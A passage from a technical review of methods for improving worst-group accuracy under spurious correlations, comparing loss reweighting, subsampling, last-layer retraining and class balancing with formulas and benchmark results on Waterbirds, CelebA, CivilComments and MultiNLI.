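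Reweighting can still affect large networks by changing what they learn before they fit all the data. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models this phase. A strong penalty can also preserve the effect by keeping the network from fitting every example.

### Last layers with fewer features than examples

A last layer has far fewer parameters than a whole network, so it may be unable to fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this case and concluded the opposite, that weighting is better than subsampling. Their theory covers two classes of unequal size, with no spurious feature and no groups within the classes.

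The main quantity is the number of features d divided by the number of retraining examples n:

$$\delta = \frac{d}{n}.$$

With a fixed number of features, δ approaches 0 as the amount of data grows. If δ is above 1, the layer has more features than examples and can fit every example. The theory covers values between 0 and 1. It assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, that training minimizes a squared loss, and that d and n both become large while their ratio stays fixed.

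Let $\pi_+$ be the share of the rare class and $\pi_-$ the share of the common one. The usual weight on the rare class is $\pi_-/\pi_+$. Stromberg and colleagues prove that this is too small to equalize the two error rates, because the layer partly overfits the few rare examples. The weight that does equalize them is

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}, \qquad \text{provided that } \delta < 2\pi_+.$$

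The extra term disappears when the classes are equal in size or data are unlimited. As δ approaches twice the rare class's share, the corrected weight grows without limit. Beyond that point, no weight can make accuracy on the rare class equal accuracy on the common one.

The condition has a simple interpretation. Since $\pi_+$ is the number of rare examples divided by n, multiplying both sides by n gives

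$$d < 2\,n_{\min}.$$

The right side is the size of a class-balanced subset, so the corrected weight exists only when subsampling would leave more examples than features.

The theory also predicts how much accuracy each method loses. The signal strength s is the distance from each class mean to the midpoint between them, measured in standard deviations. With the corrected weight, both classes have the error

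$$Q\!\left(\frac{s^2\sqrt{1-\Delta}}{\sqrt{\Delta+s^2}}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\delta}{4\pi_+}+\frac{\delta}{4\pi_-},$$

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. Subsampling makes the classes equal but raises δ to $\delta/(2\pi_+)$, because it leaves fewer examples for the same number of features.

Take s = 2, δ = 0.2 and a rare class that makes up 20% of the data. The usual weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the corrected weight is

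$$4 + 3\cdot\frac{0.2}{0.4-0.2} = 7.$$

With the corrected weight, Δ = 0.3125 and the error is Q(1.60), or about 5.5%. Subsampling raises δ to 0.5, and the error becomes Q(1.33), or about 9.1%. With unlimited data, either method would have an error of 2.3%.

Solving the same equations for other weights and for δ = 0.35 shows how much of the benefit comes from keeping the data and how much comes from the correction. The table gives the error of the worse class.

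| Method | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 9.4% | 12.3% |
| Usual weight (4) | 5.6% | 9.1% |
| Corrected weight (7 and 25) | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Subsampling | 9.1% | 26.1% |

At δ = 0.2, nearly all the advantage over subsampling comes from keeping the data, since the usual weight is only about 0.1 points worse than the corrected one. Subsampling is barely better than doing nothing, and at δ = 0.35 it is much worse. (The theory considers a single random subset, so the averaging over ten subsets in DFR might recover some of this loss.)

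The corrected weight can also be too large. Stromberg and colleagues prove that this weight minimizes the worse class's error if increasing the weight always reduces the rare class's error. This assumption fails near the limit of δ = 0.4. A weight of 25 makes the two classes' errors equal, but the layer then depends so much on a few rare examples that even the rare class has a higher error than with a weight of 4.

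### How many features count

Stromberg and colleagues tested the weights on two image tasks. One was recognizing straight hair in CelebA, where 21% of the people have it. The other was telling planes from trucks in images from CIFAR-10, with planes making up 9% of the images. They trained a network on each task, then refitted its last layer with a range of weights on small random samples from held-out data, repeating each fit ten times.

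To apply the formula, Stromberg and colleagues had to decide what to count as a feature, because most of the network's features varied very little or repeated the information in others. They used the *effective dimension*, which they defined as the number of principal components needed to capture 99% of the variation. It was 3 for the faces and 2 for the planes and trucks.

With 20 faces, δ is 3/20 = 0.15, and the corrected weight is 5.3 instead of the usual 3.8. The corrected weight made the worse class clearly more accurate. With 1,000 faces, the two weights are almost identical, and neither was the best in practice, perhaps because the test data differed slightly from the retraining data. For planes and trucks, the corrected weight was close to the best weight, but the results with 20 images were noisy because those samples contain only one or two planes.

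These tests support using a heavier weight when the retraining set is very small. They varied only the weight, so the evidence that weighting beats subsampling comes from the theory and from simulated data. Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of effective dimension is rough.

The choice of measure matters a great deal for group balancing. The table counts all the features, 2,048 for the image networks and 768 for the language network, and uses the validation sets from which DFR takes its retraining data.

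| Benchmark | Examples | δ with all examples | Examples after subsampling | δ after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 1.7 | 532 | 3.8 |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 0.10 | 728 | 2.8 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 45,180 | 0.02 | 8,444 | 0.09 |
| MultiNLI | 82,462 | 0.01 | 3,678 | 0.21 |

On the two text benchmarks, even the balanced subset has more examples than features, so reweighting should work well. On Waterbirds, there are fewer examples than features in the layer, whether data is discarded or reweighted. CelebA falls in between, with many examples overall but few in the smallest group.

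Hill and colleagues also found a clear difference between last-layer retraining methods on CelebA. They retrained on half of the validation set and got higher worst-group accuracy with subsampling than with upsampling or upweighting, regardless of how they had balanced the classes in the first stage. Memorization could explain this result, which seems to contradict Stromberg and colleagues because δ was only about 0.2. The set contained just 91 blond men, and a layer with 2,048 features could memorize these few heavily weighted faces even if it could not fit all 10,000 pictures.

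The effective dimension suggests that only a handful of features mattered, in which case 91 examples should have been enough for weighting to work. But Hill and colleagues used no penalty, and without one, features that vary little may still help a layer memorize examples. Their experiment does not test the theory directly, because it had groups instead of classes and used a different loss. It shows, however, that having more examples than features overall does not guarantee that weighting is the better choice.

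### Choosing a method

The results conflict mostly because they come from different situations. A whole network can usually fit every training example, so group weights lose their effect over long training and subsampling is safer. Reweighting can match subsampling, but only with a strong regularization penalty or early stopping, and tuning these well requires validation data with group labels.

When retraining a last layer, the size of the smallest group is a better guide to choosing between discarding and reweighting than the size of the whole retraining set. If that group has many more examples than the layer has useful features, the examples are difficult to memorize, and reweighting avoids the sampling error of discarding data. If it has only a few dozen examples and the layer has thousands of features, reweighting needs a regularization penalty to work reliably. Fitting a last layer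 is fast enough to try both methods and compare them on validation data.

The best weight also depends on the goal. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, minimize the expected loss over all the test data. They argue that the usual weights on minority groups are often too heavy, because a lighter weight reduces the random error that comes from relying on a few examples. Stromberg and colleagues recommend heavier weights because they try to equalize the errors of two classes, which can require a heavier weight even if it makes the classifier less accurate overall.

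## Whether equal group sizes are the best target

DFR, upsampling and the usual upweighting all give every group the same influence on the fit, which amounts to a group ratio of 1.0. This removes the link between the class and the spurious feature, but it can make the fit depend heavily on a few minority examples. A lower ratio might therefore give higher worst-group accuracy.

### Varying the ratio directly

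Hill and colleagues tested group ratios of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, setting the ratio separately for the training set and the retraining set. They removed examples from each class until it had the intended ratio, keeping the classes equal in size and the number of examples in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the standard networks on the examples reserved for retraining the other networks.

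Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set, and did harm when that set was worse balanced. Class-balanced retraining can help for the same reason, since it often makes group sizes more equal. Retraining at a given ratio gave roughly the same worst-group accuracy as standard training at that ratio, with the closest match on CivilComments. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds and CelebA with a Swin Transformer, a different kind of image network.

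For each retraining ratio, Hill and colleagues also correlated the worst-group accuracy of retraining with that of standard training. The correlations averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.74 on CelebA, 0.997 on CivilComments and 0.80 on MultiNLI. On CelebA they ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 across retraining ratios. Each coefficient covers only five training ratios, and a correlation can be near 1 even when accuracy barely changes, so the direct comparisons are better evidence.

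The exception was MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1.0. Hill and colleagues explain that the best mix for MultiNLI gives the majority groups more than an equal share. This fits Idrissi and colleagues' explanation for the weak results of group balancing on MultiNLI.

The experiment included no ratios between 0.5 and 1.0, so it could have missed a best value in that range. *Partial Resampling of Imbalanced Data* (Kamalov, Atiya and Elreedy, 2022) compared ten sampling methods on 20 datasets and found that the best ratio was usually between 0.7 and 0.8. Those datasets had rare classes rather than rare groups, so the result may not apply to groups.

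Holding the number of examples constant also removes the main cost of balancing. When someone subsamples the majority group in a class to reach a ratio r, the class keeps

$$n_{\min}\left(1+\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

examples. A ratio of 0.5 keeps 50% more data than a ratio of 1.0, and a ratio of 0.2 keeps three times as much. Equal groups could therefore be best for a fixed number of examples and still not be worth the data they cost.

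*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that how training data is divided among groups is crucial to a group's accuracy in some cases and makes no difference in others. It uses how separable the groups are in the network's internal features to predict which case applies.

### The bias-variance argument

Holstege and colleagues used linear regression to show why equal weights can be too heavy on the minority. In their model, the outcome for an example from group g is

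$$y = a_g + \beta\cdot x + \varepsilon,$$

where x contains d independent features and ε is random noise with variance σ². The minority group has intercept $a_1$ and the majority group has intercept $a_0$, but the slopes β are the same. The fitted model does not use the group label, so it has to use one intercept for both groups.

Let π be the minority's share of the n training examples, t its share of the test data, and w its share of the total weight in the fit. Without reweighting, w = π. The fitted intercept is on average about $w a_1 + (1-w)a_0$, so it is off by $(1-w)(a_1-a_0)$ for the minority and by $w(a_1-a_0)$ for the majority. Squaring these errors and averaging them over the test data gives the bias term:

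$$B(w) = \big[t(1-w)^2 + (1-t)w^2\big](a_1-a_0)^2.$$

Bias is lowest at w = t, when the weights match the test data. The variance term measures how much the fit depends on which examples happened to be in the training set:

$$V(w) = \sigma^2\,\frac{d+1}{n}\left[\frac{w^2}{\pi}+\frac{(1-w)^2}{1-\pi}\right].$$

Variance is lowest at w = π. It rises quickly when a small group gets a large weight, because $w^2$ is divided by a small π. The expected test loss is approximately B(w) + V(w) + σ², and setting its derivative to zero gives

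$$(a_1-a_0)^2(w-t) + \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,\pi(1-\pi)}(w-\pi) = 0.$$

The best weight is therefore

$$w^* = \frac{t+\eta\,\pi}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\,\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

The best weight lies between the test share t and the training share π. With unlimited data, η is zero and the best weight equals the test share. More features, more noise or a smaller minority group increases η and moves the best weight towards the training share.

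Take 100 features, 2,000 examples, a 5% minority, noise with variance 1, an intercept gap of 1 and a test set with equal groups. Then

$$\eta = \frac{101}{2{,}000\times 0.05\times 0.95} \approx 1.06, \qquad w^* = \frac{0.5+1.06\times 0.05}{2.06}\approx 0.27.$$

The minority should get about 27% of the weight instead of 50%, which is a group ratio of about 0.37. The table compares three choices, leaving out the noise that no model can predict.

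| Minority weight | Bias | Variance | Average loss on equal groups | Loss on the worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no reweighting) | 0.453 | 0.051 | 0.503 | 0.953 |
| 0.27 | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.405 | 0.635 |
| 0.50 (equal groups) | 0.250 | 0.266 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

Equal weights give a slightly higher average loss than no reweighting. Subsampling to equal groups would be worse still, because it would leave only 200 examples. The formula gives a variance of 0.505 for that sample size, and it probably underestimates the variance when there are only about two examples per feature.

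### Average loss or the worst group

Equal weights do better in the last column of the table. A weight of 0.27 minimizes the average loss over equal groups, but it leaves the minority with a higher loss than equal weights would. The best weight depends on whether the aim is to lower the average loss or the minority's loss, and the same model can be used to calculate how far apart the two best weights are.

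Both groups have the same variance term in this model, so the minority's loss is $(1-w)^2(a_1-a_0)^2 + V(w)$. For any weight below 0.5, the minority is the worse group. The weight that minimizes the worse group's loss is then

$$\min\left(\frac12,\; \frac{1+\eta\,\pi}{1+\eta}\right).$$

The next table keeps the 5% minority and the other settings but changes the number of examples.

| Training examples | Minority examples | Best weight for average loss | Best weight for the worse group |
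|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

With 100 or more minority examples, equal group weights give the best accuracy on the worse group, though average accuracy would be higher with less weight on the minority. With fewer than about 96, less weight on the minority improves even the worse group's accuracy, because equal weights make the fit depend too much on a few examples.

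These thresholds don't apply directly to image or text classifiers. In the regression model, no feature identifies an example's group, so the model can reduce error on one group only by increasing it on the other. A classifier with good core features can often be accurate on both. The regression model also lacks DFR's penalty on large weights.

The natural mix of groups may not be the best one to train on, even when the aim is the lowest average loss on that mix. *Representation Matters* (2021) shows that if the groups are equally hard to learn, the minority should make up more of the training set than of the population. If each group's error is proportional to $1/n_g$, the best group sizes are proportional to the square roots of the population shares, so a 5% minority should make up about 19% of the training data. This result is about which examples to collect. When more minority examples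 are available, collecting them is a better option than reweighting.

### Optimizing the weights of existing methods

To find better weights, Holstege and colleagues split the data into fitting and validation sets. They start with a method's standard weights and fit the last layer. They then calculate how the validation loss would change if each group's weight changed slightly, adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and refit. After 100 or 200 rounds, they keep the weights with the lowest validation loss. For DFR and subsampling, the procedure adjusts what fraction of each group to keep, and always keeps all of the smallest group.

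They applied this procedure to five methods. For upweighting, subsampling and DFR, it minimized the average loss with each group counted equally. For Group DRO and *Just Train Twice* (2021), which upweights the training examples that a first network gets wrong, it minimized the loss of the worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first with standard weights and then with optimized weights, averaged over five runs. The version of MultiNLI used here is smaller and has two classes.

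| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting | 82.6 → 85.4 | 85.7 → 87.0 | 72.1 → 76.1 |
| Subsampling | 81.9 → 85.5 | 87.6 → 83.3 | 73.1 → 74.2 |
| DFR | 82.3 → 84.0 | 81.0 → 81.2 | 78.2 → 79.7 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 → 88.5 | 85.3 → 89.7 | 75.7 → 76.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 79.3 → 84.9 | 79.2 → 75.6 | 72.4 → 76.2 |

In 12 of the 15 cases, optimized weights improved the measure they were optimized for, at a 10% significance level. When that measure was average loss, worst-group accuracy usually rose too. The gains for DFR were modest, at 1.7 points on Waterbirds, 0.2 on CelebA and 1.5 on MultiNLI. The comparison may have slightly favoured the standard weights, because both versions used the L1 penalty that worked best with the standard weights.

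The two aims diverged on real data when subsampling was used on CelebA. Optimized weights left the average of the group accuracies almost unchanged (89.1% before and 89.2% after) but lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.3 points, so equal groups were better for the worst group. With Group DRO, the procedure targeted the worst group directly, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose by 4.3 points. The loss for Just Train Twice has a different cause, since the procedure failed to find better weights even on the validation set.

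DFR's score on Waterbirds is about ten points below its published score because Holstege and colleagues gave the validation set the same skewed mix of groups as the training set. With that mix, the 1,199 validation pictures would include about 14 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the usual validation set.

The theory predicts larger gains when data are scarce, and the results partly support this. Gains were larger on Waterbirds than on the other two datasets. When Holstege and colleagues repeated the upweighting experiment on smaller samples of CelebA, the gain was largest with about 10% of the data and smaller at 5%. They suspect the procedure was starting to overfit the validation set, which at that size would contain only about nine blond men.

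### Weighting individual examples

Group weights treat all the examples in a group alike. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, instead learn a weight for every example. Their method uses group-labelled data to choose the weights and fits the last layer on other data that need only class labels:

1. Set aside a random 10% of the training set, and train the network on the rest by standard training.
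2. Freeze the feature extractor. Split the group-labelled validation set into two halves, a target set for learning the weights and a validation set for choosing the final classifier.
3. Give every example in the 10% the same weight, and fit a new last layer to them.
4. Measure the loss of each group in the target set, and increase the importance of the groups with high losses.
5. Estimate how a small increase in each example's weight would change the target loss.
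6. Lower the weights of examples that would increase the target loss and raise the weights of those that would reduce it. Set any negative weights to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to 1.
7. Refit the last layer and repeat steps 4 to 6 for 50 or 100 rounds. Keep the last layer that does best on the worst group of the validation set.

The estimate in step 5 is an *influence function*:

$$I_i = -\,g_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_i.$$

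Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example i with respect to the last layer's parameters, and $g_{\text{target}}$ is the same gradient for the target set, with the groups weighted as in step 4. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, and it accounts for how the whole layer would shift after a refit. If $I_i$ is negative, giving the example more weight should reduce the target loss. Calculating $H^{-1}$ would take an enormous amount of computation for a whole network, but it is feasible for one layer. The second stage took about five minutes on Waterbirds and 15 on CivilComments.

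The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, using the 16-group version of CivilComments. The DFR scores are the ones that Kirichenko and colleagues published.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR (equal groups) | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 81.5 |
| Learned weights | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 82.5 |
| Learned weights, without H | 87.5 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 79.4 |

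Learned weights did better on the two text benchmarks, most clearly on MultiNLI, where Hill and colleagues also found equal groups to be a poor target. They made no difference on Waterbirds and did slightly worse on CelebA. Qiao and colleagues also ran both methods on the same network for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. Learned weights reached 78.2% and DFR reached 71.4%, but the learned-weights result varied considerably between runs.

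In the best classifiers, the minority groups had gained weight and most majority groups had lost it, but the group totals were not equal. The unequal totals did not necessarily cause the improvement. Weights also varied widely within each group, so choosing useful examples may have helped more than changing the group ratio. The two methods also fit the last layer on different data. The experiments by Holstege and colleagues are a cleaner test of the ratio because all examples in a group share one weight.

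The Waterbirds result is still notable for very small groups. The 10% set aside contains 479 pictures, of which only about six would be waterbirds on land, yet the method matched DFR, which fits on 133 such pictures. The missing information came from the target set, which has about 66 more and was used to determine which of the 479 pictures were useful.

Learned weights can also compensate for wrong class labels. When Qiao and colleagues assigned the wrong class to up to 40% of the examples set aside, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly because the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. This requires a clean target set, so its labels should be checked first.

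The target set does not need equal groups either. In the method of Jo and colleagues, the reference data that guide the weights are mostly minority examples and may include no majority examples.

### When validation labels are scarce too

Learning weights requires group-labelled data, and a tiny minority group is usually rare in the validation set too. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* kept the validation data as skewed as the training data and found that having too few minority examples made choosing models and settings unreliable.

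If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is 85%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points with 66 examples and about 12 points with nine. The gains from better weights in the experiments above were mostly between 1 and 4 points. Comparing two classifiers on the same examples or using the loss instead of accuracy reduces the noise, but nine examples are still very few for choosing between similar weights.

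Splitting the labels makes the shortage worse. Qiao and colleagues found on CelebA that the weights easily overfit if the same examples serve as both target set and validation set, so the labels have to be divided between the two, which leaves only about 91 blond men in each half. Group weights should overfit less easily than weights on individual examples, because four groups have only three free weights, whereas their method learns 479 on Waterbirds.

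Tests with smaller validation sets suggest that the objection is serious only when the sets are very small. *Just Train Twice* kept its high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA with a tenth of the validation data, but lost accuracy on CelebA with a twentieth. A twentieth includes about nine blond men, roughly the group size at which the gains found by Holstege and colleagues also shrank. In *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023), worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.8% with the full group-labelled validation set, 89.1% with 20% of it, 88.4% with 10% and 86.2% with 5%. The full validation set without any group labels gave better results than the smaller labelled sets. Both papers used the labels to choose a few settings, so methods that learn hundreds of weights may need more labelled data.

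At the smallest sizes, it may be better to use every label for fitting. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) describes a case where 5% of the validation set contained only seven examples of the minority group. All the labelled examples were used both to retrain the last layer and to choose the classifier by worst-group accuracy. A strong L2 penalty limited the overfitting.

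Equal weights are probably furthest from the best choice when the minority has only a few dozen examples or fewer, but that is also too little data to find better weights reliably. A stronger penalty may provide some of the same benefit as better weights. Holstege and colleagues found that accuracy on Waterbirds varied less with the strength of the L1 penalty after they optimized the weights, which suggests that better weights can partly make up for a poorly chosen penalty.

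## Balancing classes instead of groups

Group balancing needs group labels for at least part of the data, and the groups can't be labeled until someone identifies the spurious feature. Class balancing needs only class labels, which a classifier's training set already includes. It equalizes the classes by subsampling, upsampling or upweighting, but leaves the proportions of groups within each class unchanged. Its effect on a minority group therefore depends on which class the group belongs to.

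### What equal classes do to the groups

Suppose the larger class has c times as many examples as the smaller one. Class subsampling keeps all of the smaller class and a random 1/c of the larger one, so every group in the larger class shrinks by the same factor. The table gives the expected group sizes for three benchmarks. It omits MultiNLI because its classes are already almost equal in size.

| Benchmark | Group | Before | After | Share before | Share after |
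|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (c = 3.3) | landbird, land | 3,498 | 1,057 | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 56 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 56 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 22.0% | 47.5% |
| CelebA (c = 5.7) | non-blond, female | 71,629 | 12,550 | 44.0% | 25.9% |
| | non-blond, male | 66,874 | 11,717 | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 22,880 | 14.1% | 47.1% |
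| | blond, male | 1,387 | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| CivilComments (c = 7.8) | non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 | 18,958 | 55.1% | 31.1% |
| | non-toxic, identity | 90,337 | 11,557 | 33.6% | 18.9% |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 12,731 | 4.7% | 20.9% |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 17,784 | 6.6% | 29.1% |

Balancing the classes on Waterbirds cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113, which leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. On CelebA, it removes only non-blond people, so all 1,387 blond men stay and their share of the data more than triples. On CivilComments, balancing the classes nearly balances the groups too, because no single group dominates either class.

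The change in proportions is easiest to follow through the odds. If a classifier knew only the spurious feature s, its best estimate of the odds of the smaller class would be the ratio of the two group sizes. Class balancing multiplies that ratio by c, whatever the value of s:

$$\text{odds}(\text{smaller class}\mid s) = c\cdot\frac{n_{\text{small},\,s}}{n_{\text{large},\,s}}.$$

Class balancing raises the odds that a man in CelebA is blond from 0.02 to 0.12. Equal groups would make the odds 1, so class balancing covers about 45% of the distance on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale of the logits. On Waterbirds, it helps one minority group and hurts the other. The odds that a bird on land is a waterbird rise from 0.016 to 0.053, but the odds that a bird on water is a landbird fall from 0.17 to 0.053.

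Class balancing does not change the correlation inside the classes, so the spurious feature stays just as informative. In CelebA, the odds of being blond are about 15 times as high for a woman as for a man, both before and after balancing. Balancing does remove the general bias towards the larger class, which can restore any accuracy that a minority group lost to that bias.

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte and colleagues generalize this, arguing that class subsampling does harm when a small minority group belongs to the larger class. They attribute the harm to the drop in the group's share. However, upsampling and upweighting reduce that share by the same amount while keeping all 184 landbirds on water. If subsampling does worse than those two methods, the loss of examples is the more likely reason.

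### Whole networks trained on equal classes

LaBonte and colleagues tested the rule by fine-tuning whole networks with each kind of class balancing. They used the image network ConvNeXt-V2 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments. They kept standard settings, ran each experiment three times, and trained without early stopping until the training loss was close to zero. On CelebA, this took about three times as many steps as usual.

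With both upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell during training until it was no better than without class balancing. Subsampling did not cause this decline on either dataset, but it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, as the rule predicts. The image results were similar with two other kinds of network.

LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the minority group in the smaller class. In 20 passes through CelebA with upsampling, each blond person appears about 67 times and each non-blond person about 12 times, so the network has many chances to memorize the 1,387 blond men. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because each waterbird appears about 215 times in the 100 passes through Waterbirds, and upsampling did not collapse there.

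Their remedy combines the two methods. It first subsamples the larger class to an intermediate ratio, then upsamples the smaller class until the two are balanced. With a 2:1 ratio on Waterbirds, 2,226 landbirds remain, including about 111 on water, and each waterbird appears twice as often as each landbird, instead of 3.3 times as often with upsampling alone.

The best mixture beat all three simple methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 81.1% at 2:1, only slightly above the 79.9% from upsampling alone, and on CivilComments it was 77.6% at 3:1. On CelebA the mixture made the collapse less severe, but plain subsampling was still better, at 74.1%. Removing data was necessary, because when LaBonte and colleagues kept the whole dataset and only sampled the classes less unequally, the classes stayed partly unbalanced and the results were worse.

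Choosing the mixture did not require group labels. On all three datasets, the option with the highest *worst-class accuracy* (the lower of the two classes' accuracies on validation data) also had the highest worst-group accuracy.

Class balancing also changed the effect of model size. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with between about 3 million and 109 million parameters. Larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the class-balancing method suited the dataset. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments. Earlier findings that larger models do worse on minority groups may be partly due to unbalanced classes, although those experiments also used networks with less pretraining.

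Even with balanced classes, the networks' features still differed between groups. For each group, LaBonte and colleagues measured the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most. Within a class, this variance was at least as large for the minority group as for the majority group, except in one run on CelebA. The class with the largest difference in variance between its groups usually also had the largest accuracy gap. This correlation doesn't establish that widely scattered features make a group harder to classify, though they may.

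### A conflict over subsampling

Idrissi and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite. They found class upsampling competitive and advised against class subsampling. The table gives their worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class upsampling | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
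| Class subsampling | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |

Tuning and early stopping account for much of the disagreement about upsampling. Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method with group labels, and their best upsampling run on CelebA stopped after about 19 of 60 passes. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% even among the five best combinations of settings for upsampling. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, which needs no group labels, upsampling's mean worst-group accuracy fell from 76.2% to 63.1%.

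Their check suggests this is only part of the answer. Without early stopping and with a weak penalty on the weights, upsampling still averaged 69.7%, while subsampling fell to 61.1%. But these runs were shorter on CivilComments (7 passes over the data, compared with 20 for LaBonte and colleagues), so there was less time for a collapse.

The two groups of researchers disagree less in their results for class subsampling than in their advice about it. Both found that it does harm on Waterbirds. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues got 79.9% with it, which is higher than the 74.1% that led LaBonte and colleagues to recommend it. It looks unhelpful in the table only because carefully tuned standard training did equally well. The results do conflict on CivilComments. Class subsampling makes the groups there nearly equal and should help, but it scored 51.2%, which neither tuning nor early stopping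 explains.

Subsampling is unlikely to leave out the worst group altogether, although Idrissi and colleagues suggest it may because the group has so few examples. In the three datasets with unequal classes, the smallest group belongs to the smaller class, and subsampling keeps all of that class. Even for landbirds on water, a random draw would keep 56 pictures, give or take about six.

The MultiNLI results give an idea of how noisy the table is. Class subsampling removes only 309 of the dataset's 206,175 sentence pairs, so it is practically the same as standard training, yet it scored 2.7 points lower. Nearly all of that gap must come from chance and the random search over settings, so other differences of this size in the table deserve little weight.

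### Retraining only the last layer

Class balancing is more dependable when applied only to the last layer. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on half of the validation set, drawing examples without balancing, with equal classes, or with equal groups (their version of DFR). The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first column, calculated from the validation counts, gives the smallest group's share of the retraining data once the classes are equal.

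| Benchmark | Smallest group's share with equal classes | No balancing | Equal classes | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25% | 88.0 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| CivilComments | 19% | 57.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| CelebA | 3% | 41.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 64.6 | 64.7 | 70.8 |

Averaged over the benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was 63.0% after retraining without balancing, 77.9% with equal classes and 83.0% with equal groups, as in DFR. Retraining with equal classes thus reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, and retraining without balancing reached 76%. Class balancing provided about three quarters of the improvement over no balancing that group balancing did.

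The average combines two quite different situations. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, equal classes produce equal or nearly equal groups, so class balancing is almost the same procedure as DFR. The Waterbirds result depends on the validation set having evenly split backgrounds. If the retraining set had the same mix as the training data, class balancing would leave each minority group with a share of only 2.5%. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the smallest group stays rare, and class balancing falls short of DFR by 13 points on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI.

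CelebA also shows that bias towards the larger class can lower worst-group accuracy as much as the spurious feature does. Balancing the classes raised worst-group accuracy by 32 points, even though men still made up only 6% of the blond examples. Without balancing, the classifier is biased towards labelling blond men as non-blond because most people in the data are non-blond and because nearly all the men are. Class balancing removes the first cause.

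How the classes were balanced made little difference at this stage. LaBonte and colleagues got 73.7% on CelebA with upsampling and 74.6% with subsampling, and the gaps on the other benchmarks were smaller. Balancing the classes when training the rest of the network was also unnecessary. After an unbalanced first stage, class-balanced retraining reached 92.3% on Waterbirds, 71.1% on CelebA, 78.4% on CivilComments and 64.7% on MultiNLI, at most about 2.6 points below the results after a balanced first stage. So someone who already has a trained network can get most of the benefit without retraining the rest of it.

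### The "free lunch" dispute

These experiments used validation data that is not normally used for training. LaBonte and colleagues next worked with only a single training set. They trained a network on 95% of the data and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, then compared it with a network trained on all the data. They balanced the classes in all three training steps. They tuned no settings, so the experiment used no group labels.

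They called the result a "free lunch" because holding data back improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points without requiring extra resources. The appendix contains two conflicting sets of figures for this experiment. One reports the best of four ways of splitting the data. The table shows both sets, in percent.

| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
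| All data, no retraining | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| Split and retrain (95% and 5%) | 72.4 | 74.1 | 80.7 | 64.4 |
| Split and retrain (best of four splits) | 77.4 | 73.0 | 77.9 | 63.0 |

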